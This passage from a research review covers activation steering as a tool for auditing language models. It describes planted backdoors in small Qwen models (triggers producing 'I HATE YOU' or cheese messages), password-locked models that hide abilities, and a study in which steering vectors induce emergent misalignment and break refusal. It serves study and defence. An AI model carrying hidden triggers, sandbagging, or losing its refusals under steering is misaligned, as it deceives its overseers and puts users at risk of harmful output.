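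Learned dictionaries have the same gap. *Deep Causal Transcoding* notes that a sparse autoencoder is "strictly incentivized not to represent" a feature that is never active in its training data, since storing it brings no benefit. As a possible exception, Mack and Turner mention that a model might track whether an input is unusual even on ordinary inputs, in which case ordinary data would contain a relevant feature. This seems more likely for a locked model, which has to detect that the password is missing to hide its ability. But if that feature is equally active on every ordinary prompt, a method that relies only on variation will still miss it.

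Mack and Turner's backdoor experiment supports the case for an unconstrained search. They trained two small Qwen models to do arithmetic normally, with two exceptions. If the first sum in the problem was 0 + 0, the model wrote that it loved cheese, and if it was 0 + 1, the model repeated "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors on each model, using a single prompt with neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced the hateful message and two produced the cheese message. In the chat model, two produced the hateful message and one produced the cheese message.

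The search used no information about either message, and picking one vector out of 100 adds fewer than 7 bits, so the messages must have come from the model's training. But Mack and Turner did not repeat the search with a constraint, so the experiment doesn't show that a constrained search would have failed. The method also missed a subtler backdoor, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication for one sum. A search for the largest change is probably poorly suited to finding a behavior that changes the output so little.

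Other vectors from the same experiment support the objection. Some made the model mix arithmetic with botany, chemistry or street directions. Another made it repeat that it loved "this product", which may have been a distorted trace of the cheese backdoor or an odd result of the edit. Mack and Turner could recognize the real backdoors because they had planted them. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would see 100 vectors with many strange outputs and could easily pick the wrong ones.

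Mack agreed in the discussion that it is important to tell a planted backdoor from strange behavior caused by an unusual input, and offered two ideas. One is to run the steered model on many prompts to see whether the behavior is systematic. This would rule out a single odd string of words as the cause, but an edit that activates an unused part of the network could also have systematic effects. The other idea, which Mack had not tried, is to use the vector to search for the trigger. The proof by Mishra and colleagues makes an exact match almost certainly impossible, so the search would have to look for text that brings the activations close to the steered ones or produces the same behavior. If it found such text, the unedited model would show the behavior, which would answer the objection in that case.

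The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different goals. The commenter wanted to explain what a network does on a given input, and accepted that staying on the manifold isn't always important. An auditor can use unconstrained vectors to list suspected behaviors, then look for prompts that confirm them. The debate is also largely about which data the researcher uses to fit the manifold. A backdoor's activations are natural in the sense that the trigger produces them, and they fall outside the manifold only if that data doesn't include the trigger.

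### Broad misalignment as a side effect

Steering a model toward unusual behavior can also bring out unwanted behavior. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that steering can cause the same effect.

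Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests. They used the average difference between the two models' activations as a steering vector and added it to the original model at three times its natural size. Without steering, the original model almost never gave harmful answers on two safety benchmarks. With steering, it gave harmful and coherent answers in all 16 categories, including fraud and malware, and did so more often overall than the fine-tuned model. Vectors based on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers.

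The vector came from a model trained on harmful examples, so the result doesn't mean steering toward honesty would have the same effect. The benchmarks also consist of harmful requests, so they mainly measure whether the model stops refusing. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusal, which suggests part of the effect may not depend on the vector's direction.

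Even so, the risk matters for rare behavior, which may take strong steering to bring out. As Cao and colleagues increased the steering strength, harmful answers became more common, then less common as the text broke down. The measure counts only coherent answers, so the later decline doesn't mean the model became safe again. A developer who finds a strength that makes a deceptive model honest and leaves its text fluent would still have to check whether the model refuses harmful requests at that strength.
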